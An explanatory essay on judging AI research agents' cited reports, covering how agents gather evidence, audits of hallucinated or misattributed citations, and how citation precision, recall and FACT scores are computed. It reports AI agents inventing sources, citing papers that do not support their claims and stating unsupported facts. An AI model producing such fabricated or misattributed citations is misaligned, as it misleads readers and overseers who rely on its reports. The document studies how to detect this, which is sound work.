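# Telling reliable AI research agents from ones that write plausible but unsupported reports

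## How research agents write cited reports, and what would make one reliable

An AI research agent takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. It is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, which in this case can also use tools such as a search engine. Companies usually sell these agents under the name "deep research". OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one, and according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, the products differ in speed and citation style, but their underlying designs are becoming more alike. OpenAI said in *Introducing deep research* (2025), the announcement of its agent, that it takes 5 to 30 minutes to do work that would take a person many hours.

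OpenAI also conceded there that the agent sometimes hallucinates. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) uses "hallucination" to mean a false statement that looks plausible at a glance. OpenAI added that the agent could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. People tend to commission research reports on subjects they don't know well, so they are badly placed to notice these faults. A reliable agent would produce reports that such people could act on without redoing the research, but it is hard to recognise one from the outside.

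### The working loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, strip the agent down to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, meaning a short extract from the page. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent alternates between the two, choosing each action in the light of everything it has seen so far, until it decides to stop. By then it has an evidence pool, D, and the language model writes the report r from the question q and that pool:

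r = f_θ(q, D)

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, which encode what the model learned. The report can therefore draw on that learned information as well as the pages in D, and the formula doesn't restrict the model to the pages.

Real systems make a plan before starting this loop. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT shows the user a research plan to edit before the work starts, and Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a similar option. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that wrote a plan and saved it to a separate memory, because the model could hold only 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once and might otherwise lose the plan. The lead agent then started several subagents, which searched different parts of the question in parallel and returned their findings.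 After reading the findings, the lead agent either started more subagents or moved on to the report.

The note-taking is easiest to follow in *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), a system from Alibaba that splits the work between a planner and a writer. After each search, a model uses titles and snippets to pick which pages to open. It writes a short summary of each opened page for the planner and stores quotations and data points from the page in a "memory bank" under ID numbers. The planner keeps revising an outline as material comes in, and lists the IDs of the relevant evidence beside each section. Li and colleagues object to fixing the outline at the start, because the model then has to base it on its own, often outdated, knowledge.

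The writer then works on one section at a time. It pulls from the memory bank only the items that the outline lists for that section, reasons about them, writes the section, and clears them from its working text. It works this way because a planner often goes through more than 100 web pages, and models that receive all of it at once tend to overlook details in the middle or let material from one section leak into another.

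Systems differ in when the citations go in:

- Before the prose. WebWeaver's outline already ties each section to its evidence. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement, in which the tool for writing a section takes a list of evidence IDs and makes citations mandatory.
- During the writing. The instructions to the model in *DR Tulu* (2025) require it to wrap each factual claim in a tag that carries the IDs of the snippets behind it, and forbid it to invent IDs.
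- After the writing. At Anthropic the finished report went to a separate "CitationAgent", which compared it with the collected documents and worked out where citations belonged.

*C²-Cite* (2026) distinguishes citing during generation from tracing sources afterwards, and treats the choice mostly as a trade-off between efficiency and fine-grained analysis. The distinction also matters for judging reliability. When a citation is added afterwards, some model has found a document to go with the sentence, but the sentence may have come from somewhere else. Choosing evidence IDs in advance doesn't guarantee support either, because the writing model can be given the right quotation and still write something the quotation doesn't support. Citations look the same in the finished report whichever method produced them.

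An agent can make errors at any stage of the loop. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on search snippets without opening the pages, pass over contradictions between sources, or fill a gap in the evidence from the model's memory because the report's structure requires something there. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, distinguish fabrication, where nothing the agent retrieved supports the claim, from misattribution, where the cited document doesn't support it although another retrieved document may. They also trace how errors affect later steps. If an agent invents a detail in its second round of searching, it may plan the third round around that detail, and each later step can look sensible.

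### Why citations became the main check

The case for citations predates the current products. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages. The quoted passages became the references for its answer, and people then compared pairs of answers to the same question. The researchers required references to help people make these comparisons. They argued that deciding whether a claim is true can be very hard, since claims can be technical, subjective or vague, but deciding how well a set of sources supports a claim is much easier. Raters can also follow an unambiguous procedure for judging support, so they agree with each other more often. Ordinary users can follow the sources too.

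Companies now promise that their research agents' reports will cite sources. OpenAI tells users on its help page that every deep research output has citations or source links "so you can verify the information". In *Deep Research Max*, Haas and Tadepalli (2026), two managers at Google DeepMind, advertise "fully cited analyses".

Citations are also attractive because a machine can check them. Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. Scoring a quiz is simple, but a research question rarely has an answer key. One benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench*, has 100 tasks that specialists wrote across 22 fields. In the paper presenting it, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) add that the agents' inner workings are not transparent, so the final report is the main thing researchers can assess. Citations help because researchers can compare the report with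 its sources, even when nobody knows the right answer.

Du and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models, for that comparison. (The idea spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that such judges often agree with people, but tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions.) The judge extracts each statement in a report together with the web address it cites. Where several statements give the same fact from the same address, the judge keeps one. A separate tool then downloads the text of each page, and the judge decides whether that text supports the statement, yes or no. These verdicts give an agent two scores, the share of its citations that support their statements and the average number of supported citations per task. Because no person has to read anything, a laboratory can score thousands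 of citations in an afternoon, and do it again after every change to the agent.

Readers can easily overestimate what such a score covers. Anthropic's rubric for its research agent had separate entries for "factual accuracy" and "citation accuracy", but it explained factual accuracy as whether claims match sources, not whether they are true. The rubric also needed an entry for source quality, because a claim can match an unreliable source perfectly. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the agent tended to choose content farms, sites that churn out pages to rank high in search results, over academic papers and other authoritative sources that ranked lower.

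Nakano and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They also worried that citations make answers look more authoritative, so people rely on them too much. Readers in a hurry may take the presence of citations as a reason not to check them, even though citations make checking possible.

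### Six questions about a cited report

Much confusion in this area comes from words like "accurate" and "grounded", which different papers use for different properties. ("Grounding" usually means that a text rests in some way on retrieved sources.) It helps to take the report apart into claims, a claim being one statement about the world that someone could check, and to ask about six things separately:

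1. Existence: does the cited link or reference lead to a real document?
2. Support: would someone who opened that document find the claim in it, whether or not the claim is true?
3. Reliance: did the agent get the claim from the document it cites?
4. Truth: is the claim correct about the world, whatever the cited document contains?
5. Coverage: does the report include what matters to the question, counter-evidence among it?
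6. Analytic quality: does the report weigh its evidence well, and do its conclusions follow from it?

The list runs roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Software can look up whether a reference exists, and a judge given the cited page can give an opinion on whether it supports the claim. Checking reliance requires some record of what the agent did, which the report alone doesn't contain. Checking whether a claim is true requires looking beyond the source the agent chose. Coverage is harder still to check, because an omission leaves no sentence or footnote to examine. Judging analytic quality takes a competent reader. Citation scores address existence and support most directly, so how well they indicate reliability depends on how closely the other four properties correlate with those two.

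A small example, entirely invented, gives the questions something to work on. A town council asks a research agent about electric buses and receives a report with these four sentences in it:

| | Sentence in the report | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | "They cost 40% less to run." | Source 1 |
| (2) | "Their batteries last 12 years." | Source 2 |
| (3) | "Passengers prefer them." | None |
| (4) | "The town should replace its fleet now." | Sources 1 and 3 |

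Source 1 is real, but on this point it reports only that *energy* costs are 40% lower. Source 2, a manufacturer's brochure, does give a battery life of 12 years, but the figure is false. Source 3 does not exist. The report never mentions the purchase price of a bus.

### Three uses of a score

The council might want a citation score for three purposes, and a metric that serves one well can be nearly useless for another. Before subscribing to an agent, it might want to rank several to find the best. Once it has the bus report, it might want to decide whether to send it back. A council officer with an hour to spare might want to know which of the four sentences to check.

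The reason is that a ranking averages verdicts over many reports, so a judge can be wrong about many of them and still put the agents in the right order, provided its mistakes fall on all agents alike. Han and Kim (2026) show this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, using chatbot answers rather than research reports. They took 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, on which users had voted, and had five LLM judges pick the better answer in each pair. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the individual votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet its verdicts ranked the nine systems in nearly the same order as the users' votes did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. For most pairs of systems, 25 of its verdicts were enough to identify the one that people preferred.

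Han and Kim had predicted that this would hold generally, but it didn't. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as judge, the ranking had a tau of 0.17, and the median over the five judges was 0.67 against a predicted 0.8 or more. When a judge consistently prefers one kind of answer, more verdicts only make the wrong order look more certain. Some of the disagreement on single pairs must come from the voters, since each pair had one vote from one user, and users' tastes vary. An earlier paper, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025), found that a judge's performance on single outputs doesn't always carry over to its rankings, so each use has to be tested separately.

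A metric that flags bad sentences can't average out its errors, because each verdict rests on one claim and one or two sources. A wrong verdict either sends the officer to check a sound claim or lets an error through. Flagging whole reports falls between ranking agents and flagging sentences, and some tools flag both reports and sentences. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a checker for single claims in research reports and a lighter version for screening entire documents at lower cost. But a metric that flags whole reports also has to weigh how much each sentence matters, because a report can get nineteen claims out of twenty right and still badly mislead its reader if the recommendation depends on the twentieth. The council can't use an agent's high ranking to judge the one report it has, because even the best agent on a benchmark writes some bad ones.

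## Whether the cited source exists

It might seem that software could settle with certainty whether a link or reference leads to a real document, but a program can observe only whether its request for the document succeeds. A request can fail for four quite different reasons:

- The document never existed, because the model made up the address or the title.
- The document existed, but its owner has since removed or moved it ("link rot").
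- The document exists, but behind a paywall or a barrier against automated visitors.
- The document exists and is open to everyone, but the checker's request timed out, or the server stopped answering because the checker had sent too many requests.

A citation is fabricated only if the agent invented the document. A dead link can even be mild evidence of real research, since the agent may well have found the address in a slightly outdated search index.

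### How an automatic check works, and how it goes wrong

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, describe a check for web addresses that they built at the University of Pennsylvania. Their program requests each address and reads the status code that the server returns: 200 if the page loads, 404 if the server can't find it, 403 if it refuses access, 429 if it has received too many requests. When an address fails, the program asks the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, whether it ever saved a copy. A failed address with a saved copy counts as stale, and the rest count as hallucinated:

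hallucinated URLs = non-resolving URLs − stale URLs

However, the archive holds only part of the web. If a real page disappeared before the archive saved it, the formula wrongly counts its link as a hallucination.

Rao and colleagues did not count 403 responses, which indicate a blocked visit, as failures. To test that choice, they used an automated browser to open 600 addresses that had given inconclusive responses. Of the addresses that had returned 403, 99.7% led to a page that loaded or to a working site that blocked the visit, as did 99.1% of those that had returned 429. Nearly half of the addresses where the connection had failed were dead. But a blocked visit shows only that the site is running. If a publisher blocks every automated visitor, a checker may be unable to tell an invented article address on its site from a real one.

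How an audit counts failed requests can change a score a great deal. In one part of the study, 18% of the links that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave were to Reddit, which strictly limits automated requests. The failure rate for the model's links is 8.5% if the Reddit links count as live, as spot checks suggested they were, and 26.7% if they count as dead. Jeong (2026) reports that the first version of the audit in *OpenBioRQ*, a test of biomedical research agents, counted rate-limit failures as missing records and so overstated fabrication more than tenfold. The corrected version distinguishes "found", "not found" and "temporary failure", retries the temporary failures, and counts only "not found" as fabrication.

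Many references have no link, only a title, authors and a year. A checker has to extract these details from the text and search for them in scholarly databases. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools that do this on 104 references they had verified by hand, of which 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had serious errors. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the sound ones. The other tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 sound references. At RefChecker's rate, a list of 100 references with one fake would produce about fifty false alarms, although that rate comes from only three documents.

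Some of these errors come from the databases. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a paper that Google Scholar lists but that does not exist, so a lookup there would wrongly confirm it. More often the reference is real and the lookup misses it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from scientific papers and at first failed to match 4.9% of them, usually because the source wasn't academic or the program had misread the title. Two rounds of cleaning reduced this to 1.54%, before a last search of Google Scholar. They counted as fabricated only the rise in unmatched references above the rate from before people used language models, which they treated as the checker's normal error. This is a sound way to estimate how common fabrication is across millions of papers, but the council officer can't use it to check whether one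 particular reference is real.

### What the Pennsylvania audit found

Rao and colleagues applied their check to reports that Du and colleagues had already collected for *DeepResearch Bench*. They analysed two deep research agents and eight language models with ordinary web search, which between them had cited about 23,000 addresses. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of a system's addresses failed to load, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as hallucinated. Five of the ten show the pattern:

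| System | Addresses | Failed to load | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |

Together, the agents hallucinated 10.7% of the addresses they cited, against 4.8% for the models with plain search. That difference mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, at 113 per question, and had the highest rate of all. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the plain search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited, while writing a long synthesis may lead a model to blend the patterns of several real addresses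 into a new one. They couldn't see inside either product to confirm this. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that agents as a class invent more links, though it does give a reason to look at how each agent produces them. All ten systems are now several generations old.

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful because their main check could overcount hallucinations as well as miss them. It may have missed invented addresses that returned 403 responses, but it also counted timeouts as failures and treated real pages as hallucinated if they had gone offline without an archived copy.

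A second part of the study tested three newer models on 2,177 expert questions from 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the web addresses they cited failed to load, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

The researchers then turned the check into an 83-line tool, urlhealth, and let the same three models use it on their own citations while answering 435 of the questions. The share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, most of which were probably live or blocked. It also needs a capable model to use it. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, ran the check and then proposed the same bad addresses again, in some cases over as many as 14 rounds.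 Rao and colleagues measured only whether the final links worked, so we don't know how many of the replacement pages supported the sentences that cited them.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

Jeong's *OpenBioRQ* measures both properties on the same citations. Its 12,553 biomedical research questions are unresolved, so an agent can't succeed by repeating a known answer and its usual source. The agents had up to ten rounds with ten biomedical tools, such as search in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. They cited papers and clinical trials by identifier, which makes it unusually easy to check whether a cited source exists.

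The citation audit covered three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4). Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, about 35, or 0.7%, did not exist. Most of the invented ones were trial numbers that GLM-5.1 produced from what it had learned in training.

Jeong then used a language model to check whether the title and abstract of each real source supported the claim. By this check, 15.9% of 4,649 real citations did not. One agent wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 had stayed at about 91%, but gave the PubMed number of an eye study that did not involve vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text. Only the PubMed number was wrong, and checking that the source exists would not catch the error because the number belongs to a real article.

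How far to trust the 15.9% depends on the judge. The main judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the audited models. Claude Opus 4.7, a second judge from another developer, put the rate at 10.6%. Both judges ranked the three models in the same order, and their verdicts agreed well in a sample of 118 citations (Cohen's kappa 0.755). Having the judge read full texts instead of abstracts made little difference (16.1% of 149 citations). Both judges' rates count only outright failures. The main judge found that only 37.4% of real citations fully supported their claims and 46.7% partly supported them.

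Agreement with a human reader was much weaker. An author without clinical expertise read 50 citations, a sample weighted towards ones that the judges had flagged or disputed, and found 6 that didn't support their claims. GLM-5.1 had flagged 18 of the 50 (kappa 0.29 with the reader) and Opus 11 (kappa 0.51). Both judges had flagged five of the reader's six, so the blatant cases seem real. On the others, either the judges were too strict or the reader accepted papers that were on the right topic but didn't establish the claim. Jeong leaves this open until medical experts have checked the citations. The evidence that the problem exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

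Jeong tested whether citing the wrong paper is a symptom of a poor answer generally, using 879 answers and a checklist written for each question that included whether the answer backed its claims with real evidence. The risk ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), where 1 would mean that answers with and without a wrong-paper citation were equally likely to be well grounded. The test found no detectable link, although the interval leaves room for a modest one in either direction. Answers cited at least two sources each, and 73% of those that passed the grounding check despite a wrong-paper citation also had a citation that did support its claim, so comparing whole answers could hide a link at the level of single claims. Still, the result counts somewhat against treating a few bad citations as a sign that the rest of an answer is unsupported.

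The gap between how many citations were real and how many supported their claims was widest in the benchmark's reference answers, which a language model had written. Nearly all of the cited papers existed, but about 74% of roughly 360 sampled citations didn't support their claims, so Jeong refused to grade agents against those citations. *BizSage* (2026), which compares its own research agent with rivals, found a similar problem in literature surveys. InternAgent-1.5 invented only five references in twenty surveys, but about 40% of its real references came from unrelated fields.

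### Fabricated references in published work

Low rates of fabrication can still do harm when people publish the results. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Badalova and Mayr report that one paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

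The fake references tended to fit the paper's topic and name real researchers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because the committees that write clinical guidelines rely on reviews. According to The Decoder, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that he began the audit after an AI app he was using to polish his own paper inserted a fake citation. He said several reviewers missed it before an editor noticed.

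The audit couldn't establish what caused the rise. Practical Neurology notes that careless use of AI, businesses that sell fake papers and deliberate misconduct are all possible causes, and that the researchers estimated how many of their flags were correct but not how many fakes they had missed. They may have missed many, because they left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026), and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. Zhao and colleagues matched titles instead and estimated that 0.27% of references in the same archive were hallucinated by August 2025, whereas the *Lancet* figures for early 2026 work out at less than 0.02%.

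In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting false citations, examined all 45 of the report's references. Five were accurate, 28 pointed to a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* verified the errors and KPMG took the report off several of its websites. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the references. A KPMG spokesperson quoted by Going Concern said only that the firm expects its staff to validate AI content and verify sources.

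GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the case studies that cited them. Twelve did, seven did in part and fourteen did not. In one case study, a Dutch telecoms company's "agents" were human beings, according to the source. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 with faulty details. A strict existence check would have correctly flagged this report, but it would have picked out the wrong sentences.

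### What an existence check can catch

An existence check catches invented sources, and a report with several of them deserves distrust as a whole. The check can also expose a weak agent. In Jeong's audit, GLM-5.1 invented the most identifiers, and more than half of its 97 real citations failed to support their claims, though that is a small sample.

Checking whether sources exist does little to distinguish stronger agents. Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 had existence rates of 99.6% and 99.8%, but 20.2% of Qwen's real citations failed to support their claims, compared with 13.1% of DeepSeek's. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that 12 had working links more than 94% of the time. It counted blocked pages and timeouts as failures, so when scores are this high, a difference between two agents may reflect which one cites more sites that block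 bots. Developers can also remove most of the remaining dead links with a tool like urlhealth without improving the research.

The council could therefore start with the easy step of checking whether each cited source exists. This would remove Source 3 from the bus report, but not the claim that electric buses cost 40% less to run, because the document cited for that claim is real, even though it covers only energy costs.

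## How citation precision and recall are computed

Once the council knows that Source 1 exists, it can check whether the source supports the sentence about running costs. This check requires a definition of support clear enough for two people to apply in the same way. Many of today's scores derive from a definition that researchers at Google published in 2021.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

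P can consist of several passages, and the listener may have to reason from them. In one example, the source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To agree, the listener has to add up the times, know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case because people differ in background knowledge.

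Many sentences can't be tested as written. For example, "He was 25 years old" has to be rewritten as a statement about George Harrison's age when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out before anyone can compare it with a source. In the human trials, annotators had to say whether they understood the text before seeing the source. The researchers found this order crucial because annotators who can see the source may forgive unclear writing.

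Annotators had to reject a text if any part of it went beyond the source, or if it left out important context or changed even a small detail. "According to Source 1, electric buses cost 40% less to run" fails because Source 1 gives that figure for energy costs only. But Rashkin and colleagues left truth and source quality to other measures, so the false claim that the batteries last 12 years passes because it matches the brochure.

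### Precision, recall and F1

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two scores on this test. Recall looks at the statements in an answer, and precision looks at its citations:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a source

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement. T_ps is the number that support only part of their statement, counted when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source supporting the first benefit and another the second. Both citations count, because a system shouldn't lose marks for combining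 sources.

Each score catches something that the other misses. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall, but its precision would be terrible. An answer with twenty sentences and a single good citation would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

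### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues used these scores to audit four search engines that wrote answers with citations. They put 1,450 queries to each in February and March 2023, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their statement (precision). The averages conceal large differences:

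| Search engine | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average would be. YouChat's F1 is 19%, while the ordinary average of its two scores is 37%.

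These systems came before today's research agents, so the percentages are out of date. People still cite the audit for a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness, but this is weak evidence that the answers people like best have the worst citations. The correlation rests on four points, one for each search engine, and the usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 on a five-point scale. NeevaAI also declined to answer nearly 23% of the queries, which makes the comparison less even.

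Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the result. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of the pages it cited, and copied text is nearly always supported by its source. When they asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The citations were accurate, but the answer largely didn't address the question.

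### Scoring the bus report

The council's report has four sentences and four citations, counting Source 1 twice because two sentences cite it.

| Sentence | Citation | Support | Counts towards precision | Counts towards recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) 40% less to run | Source 1 | Partial | No | No |
| (2) Batteries last 12 years | Source 2 | Full | Yes | Yes |
| (3) Passengers prefer them | None | None | No citation to count | No |
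| (4) Replace the fleet now | Source 1 | None | No | No |
| | Source 3 | None | No | |

Source 1 supports part of sentence 1, but no other source supports the rest, so the citation doesn't count under the rule for partial support. T_fs is therefore 1 and T_ps is 0, which gives a precision of 1/4. Recall is also 1/4, because only one of the four sentences has full support, so F1 is 25%. The low score is a fair warning about the report as a whole. But the only sentence that passed is the false one, so an officer who checked only the sentences that failed would miss it.

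Suppose someone fixes the report by changing sentence 1 to "Their energy costs are 40% lower", deleting sentence 3, and removing both citations from the advice in sentence 4. If the scorer treats advice as opinion that needs no source, only two statements need a source. Source 1 fully supports the first and Source 2 fully supports the second, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 100%.

The report is somewhat better, since it no longer misstates Source 1 or presents an unsupported claim about passengers as fact. But it is still bad advice, because the town would be replacing its whole fleet based on a report that gives a false battery figure and omits the purchase price. Without the low score, the council has also lost a reason to doubt the report.

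The repaired report has perfect recall only if the scorer treats the advice sentence as not needing a source. Otherwise, recall falls to 2/3.

### How ALCE and FACT automate the scores

Liu's annotators needed about four minutes for each answer, and search engine answers are much shorter than research reports. The ALCE benchmark, introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), replaces the annotators with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text entails another. φ(source, s) is 1 if the model predicts that the source entails sentence s, and 0 if not.

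For recall, ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites and tests them together. The sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and

φ(all its citations joined, s) = 1

A citation c counts towards precision if its sentence passes this recall test and c is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant when two conditions hold:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other citations joined, s) = 1

That is, c can't support the sentence alone, and the other citations can support it without c. Gao and colleagues didn't require the smallest possible set of citations, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim and readers may welcome them. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with text and images, still uses the same two formulas.

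Gao and colleagues also tried to cheat their own benchmark, ALCE. When they submitted the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, it scored 99.4% on both precision and recall. The first two sentences of that result scored 98.7%. ALCE's fluency measure exposed the first trick, and its comparison with an answer key exposed the second. The two copied sentences contained 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT working from retrieved passages.

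Correctness could also rise while citation recall fell. On a set of "explain like I'm five" questions, ChatGPT scored higher on correctness when it answered from memory and a program attached citations afterwards (18.6% against 12.0%), but its citation recall fell from 51.1% to 15.5%. Its answers were often right without resembling any retrieved passage, which made it hard to find a source to attach. The models are old, but the problem remains for research reports, which rarely come with an answer key, so a scorer usually can't measure correctness separately.

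FACT, the citation measure in *DeepResearch Bench*, was designed for research agents. Du and colleagues take the pairs of statement and web address that their LLM judge has extracted and checked, and compute two numbers:

citation accuracy = the average over tasks of (supported pairs / all pairs)

effective citations = supported pairs in all tasks / number of tasks

A task with no pairs gets an accuracy of 0. Accuracy is averaged over tasks, so a report with two citations counts as much as one with two hundred.

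Citation accuracy is a form of precision, and FACT does not measure recall. It leaves uncited statements out of the calculation unless the whole report has no citations. The original bus report would get an accuracy of 25% and one effective citation, and adding fifty more uncited claims like "Passengers prefer them" would change neither figure.

The count of effective citations partly makes up for this, because an agent that cites very little can't score well. But it can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Of the four research agents Du and colleagues tested in 2025, Perplexity's had the highest accuracy, 90.2%, with 31 effective citations per task. Google's had 81.4% accuracy and 111 effective citations. Shi, Ma and colleagues warn in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) that duplicate pages and poor sources can inflate the count, so an agent that carefully discards them may look worse. Yu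 and colleagues nevertheless use both FACT scores in their 2026 error analysis.

### Choices that move a score

Both ALCE and the 2023 audit score whole sentences, so the score depends on how the writer divides claims into sentences. If the bus report combined its first two sentences ("They cost 40% less to run, and their batteries last 12 years"), the two sources wouldn't support the whole sentence, either separately or together. Precision and recall would both fall from 25% to 0, even though the report would make the same claims.

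*ALiiCE* (2024) argues for scoring individual claims rather than whole sentences. In its example, a sentence makes two claims, and one source supports both while another supports only the second. ALCE's rule marks the second source as irrelevant, because it can't support the whole sentence and the first source can. If a program splits the sentence into claims, the second source gets credit for the one it supports. Liu and colleagues saw the appeal of smaller units but scored sentences, because linguists have no clear definition of a claim. Two programs may therefore split the same sentence into different claims.

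Some evaluators avoid the problem by requiring a format that finished research reports don't have. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for systems that write answers from retrieved documents. Entrants had to submit answers of up to 400 words, divided into sentences, with the citations for each sentence listed beside it.

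Scorers also have to decide which statements need a source. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt only text such as a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. It isn't clear that they would count advice such as "The town should replace its fleet now" as a statement about the world.

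*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, leaves the decision to an LLM judge. An uncited claim gets a recall of 0 if the judge classifies it as a factual statement that needs a source, and 1 if it classifies it as a transition, a summary or a step in the reasoning. An exempt claim also gets a precision of 1, so it enters the average as a perfect score. If the judge classified the advice in the repaired bus report as reasoning, the average would not change, because the other two claims already score 100%. But if one of those two had no support, including the advice would raise the average from 50% to 67%. Liu's method would leave an exempt sentence out of the count.

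The choice of which sentences a citation covers matters most when a paragraph has a single citation at the end. Liu and colleagues credit a citation only to the sentence that contains it, so every earlier sentence in such a paragraph counts as unsupported. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which has systems write the related-work sections of scientific papers, also accepts sources cited within a window of neighbouring sentences before and after. It also treats the description of the paper in the user's request as a source for every sentence. A wider window suits the way people write, but it tends to raise recall because more sources can count as support for each sentence. Readers may also have to search several sources to find the one that supports a claim.

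Papers differ most in how they treat partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, in both precision and recall. If these weights were applied to all the sentences and citations in the original bus report, both scores would rise from 25% to 37.5%, because sentence 1 would earn half a point.

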